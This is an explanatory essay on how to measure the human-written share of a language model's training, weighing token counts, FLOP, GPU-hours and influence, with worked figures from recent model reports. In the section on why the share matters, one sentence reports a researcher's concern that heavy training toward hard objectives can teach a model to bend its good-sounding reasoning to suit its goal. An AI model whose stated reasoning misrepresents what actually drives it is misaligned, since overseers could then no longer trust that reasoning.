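# Tokens, compute or influence: how to measure the human share of an AI model's training

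## What it means to ask how much of a model's training is human

The human share of an AI model's training is the fraction that comes from text people wrote, under a stated way of counting. Here, "AI model" means a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and software agents. Early models learned almost entirely from text people wrote. Developers now also use synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote or rewrote, and have models learn from their own attempts at tasks. How large the human share still is depends on whether each piece of training is weighted by its length, the computation spent on it, or its effect on the finished model's behavior.

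### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate". The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The program averages the penalties over all the tokens in the text, then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower that average. Each such change, computed from a batch of text, is called a gradient update. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes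 a pretraining run of 100,000 updates, each covering about two million tokens.

In pretraining, the correct prediction is always whatever the author of the text wrote next. Pretraining is therefore a form of imitation learning, which is learning by copying examples of behavior. The model learns to imitate the author, whether that is a person or another model, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

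Developers differ widely in how much model-written text they use for pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. The company chose not to use text from language models at this stage and tried to filter AI-written content out of what it collected. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models, the largest of which trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, to provide more text on its target subjects and material that is scarce on the web, such as explicit step-by-step reasoning. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, dates the first serious attempts to pretrain on synthetic data to 2023. A year later, Nemotron-CC, a dataset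 of web text, included 1.9 trillion tokens that models had written, mostly by rephrasing web pages.

The next stage, midtraining, is a shorter period of next-token prediction on selected data, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it is usually meant to strengthen particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding or handling long documents, while keeping the model's general competence. It uses large amounts of both human and synthetic text. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained two NVIDIA models on software records such as pull requests (proposed code changes), commit histories and build logs. They added a small share of agent traces, which record a model working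 through a task with tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes much heavier use of other models, which rewrote existing content into new styles and solved tasks for which no answer was available.

The last stage is post-training, which has two main parts. The first, supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on demonstrations of the behavior the developer wants, such as following instructions or adopting a format. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes these demonstrations as a much smaller, curated set. Singhal and colleagues observe that models now write most of these demonstrations. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about 85% of the fine-tuning tokens are agent trajectories. A trajectory typically combines text from several sources, since it can contain a user's request, the model's reasoning and commands, and the output of programs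 the model ran.

In the second part, reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on text it generates itself. It produces attempts, called rollouts, a test or a judge scores them, and updates make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Controllable AI* writes the objective as maximizing E[R(x)], where x is a text the model produces, R(x) is its score, and E is the average over all such texts. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining and fine-tuning, which fit a fixed dataset from outside. People still contribute to RL, and may write the tasks, state the preferences behind some scores, or program the tests. Even MAI-Thinking-1, which was pretrained on human-written text and had seen no examples of model reasoning before RL, then trained on its own words for thousands of steps.

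Developers order and divide the stages of training differently. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five separate specialists with RL, merged them, and then fine-tuned the merged model. That model's midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens, while Laguna's used about 60 billion and included the chat and instruction-following examples that other developers save for fine-tuning. Human shares measured for midtraining alone would therefore not be comparable between models, so the count has to cover the whole training run.

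### The weighted share

People want to know the human share of a model's training because many expectations about how language models behave assume that the models learned mostly by imitating people. One widely used approach to making models behave well depends on this assumption. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes methods that draw on what a model absorbed in pretraining, for instance by steering it toward the well-behaved part of that data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks later training can undermine these methods, because enough training toward very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its good-sounding thoughts to suit the goal. If that is right, it matters how much of this later training a model has had. But Pachocki also argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on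 a very large corpus, which would make pretraining the main source of a model's abilities no matter how much RL follows. The two positions are compatible, since a model could get its abilities mainly from one stage and its aims from another, but they call for different measurements.

Any count of tokens or computation fits one formula:

**human share = Σ(w × h) / Σw**

The sums run over every piece of material in the training run. For each piece, h is 1 if a person wrote it and 0 if a model did, and w is its weight. The formula gives the human share of tokens when w is the number of tokens, and the human share of compute when w is the amount of computation, usually measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

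Suppose a run consists of one human-written document and one rollout, each 1,000 tokens long. The human share is 50% by tokens. Tramel gives a common rule of thumb that training on a token takes about six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) the model uses, and generating a token takes about two. The human document then takes 6,000 operations per parameter, and the rollout takes 8,000 because the model also had to generate it. By compute, the human share of the same data is therefore 6,000 / 14,000, or 43%, though it would be 50% if generation were left out.

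A measure of the human share should weight data by how much the model trained on it, which can differ from how much the developer collected. The pretraining corpus in *Closing the Loop* holds about 2.28 trillion tokens, but the run used only 210 billion of them, about 9% of one pass. Other runs go over the same text several times. The number of unique tokens is the size of a dataset, and the number of seen tokens is that size multiplied by the number of passes. If a developer repeats a small human-written dataset more often than the rest, it will make up a larger share of seen tokens than of unique tokens.

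Influence is harder to fit into the formula. It is how much a behavior of the finished model would change if the developer removed or altered some of the training data. Suppose the training data contains an encyclopedia and a model-written paraphrase of it. If the developer removes either one, the model still learns the facts from the other, so each has an influence close to zero. Removing both would prevent the model from learning the facts, so the two influences add up to far less than the joint effect. If an ability requires two datasets together, removing either one destroys it, so each appears responsible for all of it and the total comes to 200%. Influence can also be negative, when data weakens a behavior, and it has to be calculated separately for every behavior.

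Microsoft AI lists among the obstacles to choosing training data that datasets partly complement and partly replace each other, so nobody can measure the usefulness of one apart from the rest of the mixture. In one experiment, the company trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each and changed only the proportions of the sources. The model trained on more science and mathematics was better at predicting unseen scientific text early on, but midway through training the model trained on more code overtook it on the same text. The company suspects the cause was two sources with good scientific content but many near-duplicates. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. If so, their value depended on how long training had run, and no fixed w could express it.

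### Who counts as the author

Setting the other term in the formula, h, often requires deciding who counts as a text's author. From here on, the author is whoever produced the words. Developers can usually apply this rule from their own records because they know which texts came from a model, whereas tracing the origin of every fact or idea would be guesswork. The rule does have some awkward results.

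When a model rephrases a human article, the convention counts the new text as model-written, so h is 0. In an example from Tramel, the source sentence reports that California generated about 285 TWh of electricity in 2019, nearly one-fifth of it from solar. The model's version has "roughly 285 terawatt-hours" and "close to 20%", keeping every fact but hardly any of the phrasing. *It's All Training* (2026) replaces pretraining, midtraining and post-training with a single stage that uses a fully synthetic corpus derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The human share of that training is zero, although Wikipedia's volunteers supplied the starting material. If a model only deletes text, what remains is still human writing, and h is 1. Microsoft AI used language models in this way to extract the useful parts of some web pages, allowing them to keep or remove words but never add any.

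A web page that someone wrote with AI help is harder to classify. The chatbot's sentences count as model-written and the rest as human, but the page has no labels to show which are which. The web pages in Microsoft's corpus run up to September 2025, when chatbots were already in common use, and the company says only that it made an effort to remove AI-generated content. The human share of the corpus therefore depends on how well its filters work. For text from the open web, it makes sense to treat h as the probability that a human wrote it. A page with a 70% chance of human authorship gets an h of 0.7, and the formula works as before.

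When a model answers a human question, the convention splits the document between the human and the model. The K2 Team collected about 250 million mathematics problems, had two models write out reasoning and solutions, and joined each problem with its reasoning and answer into a single pretraining document. One of the two models wrote 800 billion tokens, an average of at least 3,200 per problem, so the question is probably a small part of most documents. In the midtraining stage of *Closing the Loop*, the model reads the question but is penalized only for wrong predictions in the response, so it doesn't learn to predict the question. If w counts only the tokens that a model learns to predict, the question has a weight of zero.

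The convention is easiest to object to when a human-written test scores a rollout. Suppose a programmer writes a test that checks whether code gives the right output, and the model then writes thousands of attempts. The model wrote every word of these attempts, so h is 0 for all of them. But the programmer decided what counts as success, and that decision may shape the result more than any document in the corpus. Counts of words or computation leave it out because it reaches the model only as a pass or a fail. An influence estimate could include it, if the estimate treated the test as something a developer might change.

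Some training text has neither a human nor a model as its author. The K2 Team added questions to many of its web pages, such as how often the letter "g" occurs in the text, and a program filled in both question and answer from templates. More than 80% of the team's mathematics problems also came from automatic procedures, so even the "human question" in a question-and-answer document often has no human author. The build logs that Singhal and colleagues class as natural data are largely software output. No person produced these words, so h is 0, but they are not synthetic data either, since no language model wrote them. Subtracting a developer's synthetic share from 100% therefore gives only an upper limit on the human share.

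## The case for counting tokens

Tokens are the simplest weight for the human share formula, and developers already count them. Anyone with a full list of the datasets can check the result. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026), a study of model architecture, lists the source, settings, token count and sampling weight of every dataset used, which is enough to rebuild the source data byte for byte. The list also makes double counting easy to spot. One entry is a blend of 90 billion tokens, but the developers drew it from the other sources on the list, so it adds nothing to the total of 42.1 billion unique tokens.

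The number of tokens a model sees in training can be calculated from its training schedule. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretraining of a model called Soofi S. The first phase consisted of 794,728 gradient updates on 25,165,824 tokens each, for a total of 20.0 trillion tokens.

In pretraining, the human share of the tokens a model sees is roughly the share of compute spent on human text. Soofi S uses about 3.2 billion parameters to process each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter, training on a token takes about 19 billion operations, whoever wrote it. If people wrote half of the tokens seen, about half of the pretraining compute went into learning from people. This doesn't hold in reinforcement learning, where the model also uses compute to generate its training text.

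A token count also doesn't require retraining the model or deciding which of its behaviors matter, but it involves several other decisions, some of which can change the answer a great deal.

### Unique and seen tokens

The choice between unique and seen tokens made a large difference for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give this mixture for its pretraining on about 10 trillion tokens:

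| Source | Unique tokens | Passes | Share of unique tokens | Share of seen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 | 40% | 15% |
| Model-written rewrites of web pages | 290 billion | 5.2 | 9% | 15% |
| Other synthetic data | 290 billion | 13.8 | 9% | 40% |
| Code, human and synthetic | 820 billion | 2.4 | 25% | 20% |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 580 billion | 1.7 | 18% | 10% |

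Rewrites and other synthetic data make up 18% of the unique tokens but 55% of the seen tokens, because the model trained on them many more times than on the other data. The code category mixes human and model-written code in unknown proportions, so the human share can only be given as a range. If people wrote all the web pages, books and papers, that share is 57% to 82% of unique tokens but 25% to 45% of seen tokens.

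The figures in the table are consistent with each other. For example, 13.8 passes over 290 billion tokens come to 4 trillion, or 40% of 10 trillion. Elsewhere, Abdin and colleagues put their synthetic datasets at about 400 billion tokens, which matches neither the 290 billion for "other synthetic data" nor the 580 billion for both synthetic rows. With 400 billion in place of either figure, the model-written part, not counting code, would still be a minority of unique tokens, at 13% to 20%.

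Repetition doesn't always have this effect. Droste and colleagues publish the same kind of breakdown for Soofi S, with a token count and number of passes for every source. In the first phase, the human share is at most 47% of unique tokens and 49% of seen tokens, counting instruction-style data and machine translations as model-written. The two figures are close because the team repeated its best human text as well as its synthetic text. Training included three passes over the best English web pages and 8.4 over a selection of German ones, but only one over the largest synthetic dataset, which has 2.1 trillion tokens.

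The same breakdown lists 4.3 trillion tokens of medium-quality web pages that the team considered but did not use in training. Including them would raise the human share of unique tokens from 47% to 61%, so a count of unique tokens should cover only the data used in training.

Seen tokens better describe what a model trained on, but they overstate the contribution of text that it saw many times. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a 400-million-parameter model trained on 0.4 billion human-written tokens, repeated until further passes no longer helped. That took about 14 passes, or 5.5 billion seen tokens. The model averaged 0.436 on nine benchmarks, while one trained on 13.1 billion unique tokens averaged 0.484. Tramel cites evidence that repetition starts to hurt after about four passes, or about two in mixture-of-experts models, which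 use only some of their parameters for each token.

Phi-4's 13.8 passes look excessive by that standard, but Abdin and colleagues had tested fewer. In runs of equal length, they compared 4 passes over their synthetic data with 12, filling the remainder with new web pages. The models with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The two findings are compatible because repeated text, though worth less than new text of the same kind, can still be worth more than new text of a less useful kind.

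### Which tokens to include

A token count can include or leave out prompts that the model reads but doesn't learn to predict. If a fine-tuning example has a 300-token question from a person and a 2,700-token answer from a model, its human share is 10% with the question and zero without it. In an extreme case, Phi-4's post-training used about 250,000 preference pairs, each consisting of some text and two possible next tokens, one to make more likely and one to make less likely. Each pair trained the model on only two tokens, however long the text was. Together, the pairs contribute about half a million tokens to a run of 10 trillion, so their share of any token count is negligible, regardless of how they affected the model's behavior.

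The token totals that developers publish usually leave out rollouts, the text a model generates during its own training. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. It then went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a stage in which more than ten specialized models guided it, token by token, on text it had generated itself. None of that text is in the 20 trillion. If a model pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, half of them human, and then trains on 1 trillion tokens of its own rollouts, the human share is 50% for pretraining and 45% for the whole run. A count of seen tokens should include every rollout that the model was updated on and leave out those the developer discarded.

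Token counts also depend on the choice of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, found that a token from their tokenizer covers 4.84 bytes of English web text on average but only 3.67 bytes of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that models produce. A reasoning trace therefore takes about 32% more tokens than web text of the same size in bytes. If half of a corpus by bytes is human-written web text and the other half is model-written reasoning, the human share is 50% by bytes and 43% by tokens. This effect is smaller than that of repetition, but it can distort comparisons between models. Droste and colleagues warn that many of their counts come from the datasets' public descriptions, which use different tokenizers.

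Counting translations as human can also raise the human share by several percentage points. The second phase of Soofi S's pretraining used 571 billion tokens of German text machine-translated from English web pages. The human share of this phase is at most 36%, or 45% if translations count as human. Across all of pretraining, with each phase weighted by the tokens the model saw, the human share is at most about 46%.

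### What developers disclose

Among open datasets and models with usable figures, the human share ranges from zero to nearly 100%, and recent large ones often fall near the middle. Models wrote about 30% of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. NVIDIA has since made much more synthetic text. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes adding 230 billion tokens of instruction-style examples, three-quarters of them mathematics, to a pretraining corpus that already included rephrased web pages. At first NVIDIA rephrased only pages it rated high quality. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it also rephrased pages from the next tier down, using five prompts on pages from 110 snapshots of the web, and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens.

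Droste and colleagues list that model's mixture by category. Synthetic web text and instruction-style data make up 47% of the first phase of pretraining and 55% of the second. The code category may also contain model-written text, so the human share is at most 53% in the first phase and 45% in the second. For the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's written summary counts filtered human pages and synthetic ones together, at 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, so the human share can't be calculated from it.

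Other developers also use NVIDIA's public datasets, which supply around 70% of the about 12.5 trillion tokens in the *Motif 3* (2026) corpus and most of Soofi S's English data. The human shares of these models are similar partly because one company decided how much of the web to rephrase, so those shares are weak evidence of what developers would choose independently.

Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrased web pages, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code. The full mixture had 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into the mixture, it made up about 40% of training, but the report doesn't give the fraction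 used. The K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens leave the same uncertainty, as the amount generated is easier to find out than the amount used in training.

Tramel describes the use of synthetic data in two Chinese models but doesn't give its share of either model's training data. He puts the amount for Alibaba's Qwen3 in the "trillions" of tokens and describes how Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used rephrasing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published token counts by source for their flagship models. Without such counts, an outsider can't calculate even an upper limit on the human share. Droste and colleagues observe that even most open-weight releases include little more than the weights and a total token count.

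Some small models have trained mostly or entirely on synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes an early example from Microsoft's Phi series. Its training data had about 27 billion tokens, of which only 6 billion, all filtered code, were not synthetic, so the human share was no more than 22% of unique tokens. The French company Pleias went further with SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset released in 2025. It has over 41 billion words but derives from fewer than 60,000 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, which is about 700,000 words per article.

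### Experiments that change the share

In experiments that vary the mix of human and synthetic training text, models do not get steadily better or worse as the human share of tokens changes. The largest such study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 1,000 models. Its synthetic text was either rephrased web pages or textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch. Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on the original kind of web text. But models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds human text reached the same validation loss (prediction error on text held back from training) 5 to 10 times faster, at least when there was a lot of training data. Models trained only on the textbook-style material had clearly higher loss in many subject areas.

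The best proportion depended on the size of the model and the amount of data, but for rephrased text it tended toward about 30%. Recent open models use considerably more. In the first phase of training for both Nemotron 3 Nano and Soofi S, about 60% of the web text is synthetic. The developers may have found that larger models benefit from a higher proportion, or they may have run short of good human pages. The published shares are consistent with either explanation, so they aren't evidence that 60% is best.

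How models rephrase the text also matters. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), from Hugging Face, compares prompts, generator models and source pages using over a trillion generated tokens. Turning web pages into tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials consistently produced better training data than filtered web text or earlier synthetic datasets. Generators with more than a billion parameters gave no further benefit, which suggests that rephrasing doesn't require much knowledge. But the original data mixed with the synthetic text had a substantial effect. Two corpora with the same human share can therefore give quite different results, depending on which human text they contain and how a model produced the rest.

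*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found that the human share of the general text used in midtraining had almost no effect on how capable the model became. The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for another 10 billion tokens in three versions. All three used the same mathematics data, but the general text was either human web pages, questions and answers that a model had generated from those pages, or a mixture of the two. The average scores on six benchmarks were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, compared with 0.373 before midtraining. The developers chose the human text because it did slightly better on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The share probably mattered so little because the human and synthetic text carried the same information.

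The results for Phi-4 show that an average score can hide opposite effects on different skills. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data and compared it with an earlier Microsoft model trained on both synthetic data and web pages. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on a test of programming and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. When web rewrites made up half of the training tokens, the deficit on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. This is why the final mixture kept some human web text, even though mixtures with more synthetic data had slightly better average scores. The team also found that this gap in average scores largely closed after post-training, so the human share of pretraining tokens may matter less for the finished model than for the pretrained one.

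Much of the public worry about a falling human share concerns model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models that learn from the output of other models. Tramel summarizes the two main results, both from 2024. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models in which each generation's output replaced the data before it. Rare material disappeared first, and the models' output grew more alike. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse does not occur if the synthetic data is added to the human data instead of replacing it. If each generation adds as much model-written text as there was human text at the start, the human share is only 10% after nine generations, yet all the original human text is still there. A low human share is therefore not enough to cause collapse, and it matters more whether the human text stays in the data. In a single round of training,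 however, Kang and colleagues found that mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns expected from collapse, although rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they considered.

### Whether unequal tokens can count equally

The main objection to a token count is that it gives a page of spam the same weight as a page of a good textbook. Better data can make a large difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares its effect with that of improvements to the models themselves. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest training budget, 10^19 FLOPs, the improvement in data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for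 the improvement in models. The two gains were mostly independent, so the newer datasets helped old and new designs alike.

The datasets in this comparison consist mainly of web pages. The one for 2019 has only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that had received enough votes on the forum site Reddit. The newest uses a trained classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model from a much larger part of the web. The factor of 12 therefore comes largely from finding and selecting text, with no change in who wrote it. Human-written tokens differ greatly in value, and the human share of tokens doesn't measure that difference.

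Patel and Han caution that their models are very small by current standards. Larger models can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave so little text that they would have to repeat it dozens of times. The experiment also didn't test synthetic data. Other results show that a model-written token can be worth either more or less than a human one. Tramel reports that models trained on BeyondWeb, a DatologyAI dataset that includes rephrased pages, needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy of models trained on 180 billion tokens of an older web dataset. But Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more useful than synthetic questions.

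This is a strong objection to treating the human share of tokens as the human share of a model's abilities. It is a weaker reason to replace token counts with a measure of quality, because quality depends on the test. Synthetic tokens deserve more weight than web pages if they are judged by Phi-4's programming scores, but less if they are judged by TriviaQA. A developer who published a quality-weighted human share could raise or lower it by choosing a different benchmark. A developer who publishes a token count can still choose between unique and seen tokens, or leave out the rollouts, but anyone with the list of datasets and the number of passes can undo those choices and recalculate the share.

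## The case for counting compute and gradient updates

The case for counting compute is that text affects a language model only through gradient updates. Text that the model generates during reinforcement learning can change its weights even though that text appears in no dataset. Weighting the human share by compute covers all of the developer's optimization, including the reinforcement learning that published token totals usually leave out.

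Leaving out RL can hide large differences between models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which does not depend on RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's models show the same pattern. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives a pretraining loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. On Anthropic's index, the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Most of the difference in their scores must come from something other than how well they predicted text after pretraining, and RL is the obvious candidate.

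Compute also leaves a physical trace. An auditor who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can put an upper limit on the number of operations without seeing any of the training text. But people use "compute" for several different quantities, which can give different human shares for the same run.

### FLOP, GPU-hours, money and updates

The number of FLOP depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes, whatever the hardware. A FLOP count gives every operation the same weight, although chips work faster on less precise numbers. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that NVIDIA used both formats when it trained its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra with RL, generating the rollouts in 8-bit and calculating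 the weight updates in 16-bit.

GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours for which the developer occupies them, including time when they sit idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that links FLOP to GPU-hours and GPU-hours to money:

**GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)**

**cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour**

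Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the program achieves. For the H800, a version of the H100 common in China, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. A training run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilization then takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. If the developer pays the same hourly price throughout, each stage's share of the cost equals its share of the GPU-hours. The two shares differ if, for example, the developer generates rollouts on older, cheaper chips.

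Gradient updates seem to be the most direct measure of the four, since they are what change the model. But the number of tokens per update varies. An update in Soofi S's pretraining covered about 12 times as many tokens as one in *Closing the Loop*, so a run with the smaller batches needs about 12 times as many updates to cover the same text. A raw count of updates therefore partly reflects batch size, an engineering choice that has nothing to do with authorship. RL runs can also have very few updates. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for 90 RL steps, each using eight attempts at each of 64 problems.

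Dividing each update among the texts in its batch in proportion to their length removes the effect of batch size, but it turns the measure back into a count of seen tokens. Updates are more useful for deciding which texts to include. Any text that contributed to an update belongs in the human share formula, and its weight can come from some other quantity.

### The cost of a token

As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes six operations per parameter, and generating a token takes two. Both figures follow from the way a model processes text. Here N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is much smaller than the total number of parameters.

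To process a token, a model with N active parameters multiplies a number by each one and adds the result to a running sum. That takes two operations per parameter, or about 2N in all. Engineers call this the forward pass. It produces a probability for every possible next token, so generating a token also takes about 2N operations.

Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would change the penalty. For each parameter, it uses one multiplication and one addition to carry the error signal back to the previous layer, and another multiplication and addition to find the parameter's gradient. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations, and training on a token takes 2N + 4N = 6N. The estimate leaves out the comparisons a model makes between tokens, which take more compute as the text gets longer, so it is too low for very long documents and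 rollouts.

In RL the model generates a token and then trains on it, at a cost of 2N + 6N = 8N. Suppose a model trains on H human-written tokens, S other tokens from fixed datasets, and R tokens of its own rollouts. Its human share by FLOP is:

**6H / (6H + 6S + 8R)**

N appears in every term and cancels out, so an outsider can calculate this share without knowing the size of the model. A rollout token counts for a third more than a token from a dataset, but this makes little difference. In the earlier example of a run that ends with 1 trillion tokens of rollouts, the human share is 45% by seen tokens and 44% by FLOP. A token count that includes the rollouts therefore gives nearly the same share as a FLOP count, as long as the model trains on everything it generates. The main advantage of counting FLOP is that the developer can't easily forget to include RL.

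Epoch AI's independent estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, is consistent with the figure of 8N. Epoch estimates that the model's RL used about 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, uses about 37 billion parameters per token. Multiplying 2 trillion tokens by 8 × 37 billion gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Why RL takes a larger share of GPU-hours

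RL usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so its share of GPU-hours is higher than its share of FLOP. In pretraining, the whole text exists in advance, so the chips can process thousands of its tokens at once. In a rollout, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must generate them one at a time. At every step the chip reads the model's weights from memory but does only a little arithmetic with each weight, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Processing many rollouts together helps, but the longest ones can delay the rest, and so can the programs that score them.

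Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. If RL accounts for a fraction r of the FLOP, and pretraining's utilization is q times that of RL, then:

**RL share of GPU-hours = qr / (1 − r + qr)**

At the midpoints of both ranges, utilization is 0.25 for pretraining and 0.125 for RL, so q is 2. An RL stage with 20% of the FLOP then takes 33% of the GPU-hours. At the extremes of the ranges, its share is 16% or 64%. The 16% figure is possible only if RL uses the chips better than pretraining, which is unlikely in practice. An appendix to the same article gives a lower utilization range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10, which would put its share of GPU-hours at 27% to 90%.

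This uncertainty affects cost estimates. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1's RL at about $1 million and the pretraining of its base model at about $6 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the RL figure implies a utilization of about 0.34, which is high even for pretraining. At the utilization rates in Denain and Wu's main range for RL, the same operations would have cost $1.7 million to $6.7 million. DeepSeek may therefore have spent as much on RL as on pretraining, although RL used only a fifth as many FLOP.

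GPU-hours can also be converted into FLOP. NVIDIA reported that the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 0.30 and estimated 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A utilization of 0.05 to 0.20 would lower the estimate to between 0.25 × 10^23 and 1 × 10^23 FLOP.

FLOP are a better weight for the human share than GPU-hours or money. GPU-hours include time when chips sit idle, which adds nothing to what the model learns. A developer who wrote faster software for generating rollouts would also raise the human share of GPU-hours without changing what the model learned. GPU-hours and money are better for measuring where a company puts its resources.

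### What to include in the total

Almost every operation in a training run depends on earlier work, such as generating data or training another model. A compute count has to leave some of that work out, and the human share depends on how much it includes.

Discarded rollouts are the simplest case. RL methods often compare several attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed or all fail, the comparison gives no reason to prefer one, and a developer may throw them away. This becomes more common as a model improves. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes how the company's model began to get most training problems right during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as training went on.

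If a developer keeps a fraction f of the tokens it generates, each kept token takes 6N + 2N/f FLOPs. That is 8N if it keeps them all and 14N, including 8N for generation, if it keeps a quarter. Counting discarded rollouts lowers the human share, since the model wrote them. A compute count should leave them out, as a count of seen tokens does, because they contributed to no update. This holds even though the developer had to generate them to find the useful ones.

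A similar question arises for the compute used to generate synthetic data. Let G be the number of active parameters in the model that writes the data. Generating each token takes 2G operations, and each pass the new model makes over it in training takes 6N. If the generator has ten times as many active parameters as the new model, generation takes 77% of the combined compute with a single training pass, and 19% with 13.8 passes, as in Phi-4's pretraining. Rewriting web pages with a one-billion-parameter model, the size Hugging Face found sufficient, would add only about 2% to the compute needed to train a 14-billion-parameter model on the result.

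A consistent count would also include the compute developers use to run classifiers that select the best human-written web pages. This compute is hard to place in the formula because a person wrote the text the classifier reads, but the new model learns nothing from the classification itself.

Training a teacher model can take far more compute than generating text with it. Before starting RL, NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, according to Epoch AI. Adding all of DeepSeek-R1's RL compute to Llama-Nemotron Ultra's own would multiply the total by five. But developers trained many other models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs too, and adding its full training compute to each model's total would count the same computation many times. Including the teacher's training also doesn't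 necessarily lower the human share, because the total would then have to include the pretraining of DeepSeek-R1's base model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, much of it presumably on text that people wrote.

Some developers start from another company's model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, continued its pretraining on a mixture that emphasized code, and then applied large-scale RL. Composer 2.5 starts from the same model. Counting only Cursor's own work leaves out the pretraining in which the model learned to read and write. That pretraining should count here because Kimi K2.5's weights, unlike a teacher model's, are part of the finished model. Rush also reports that a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL, so part of what RL achieved depended on the earlier text.

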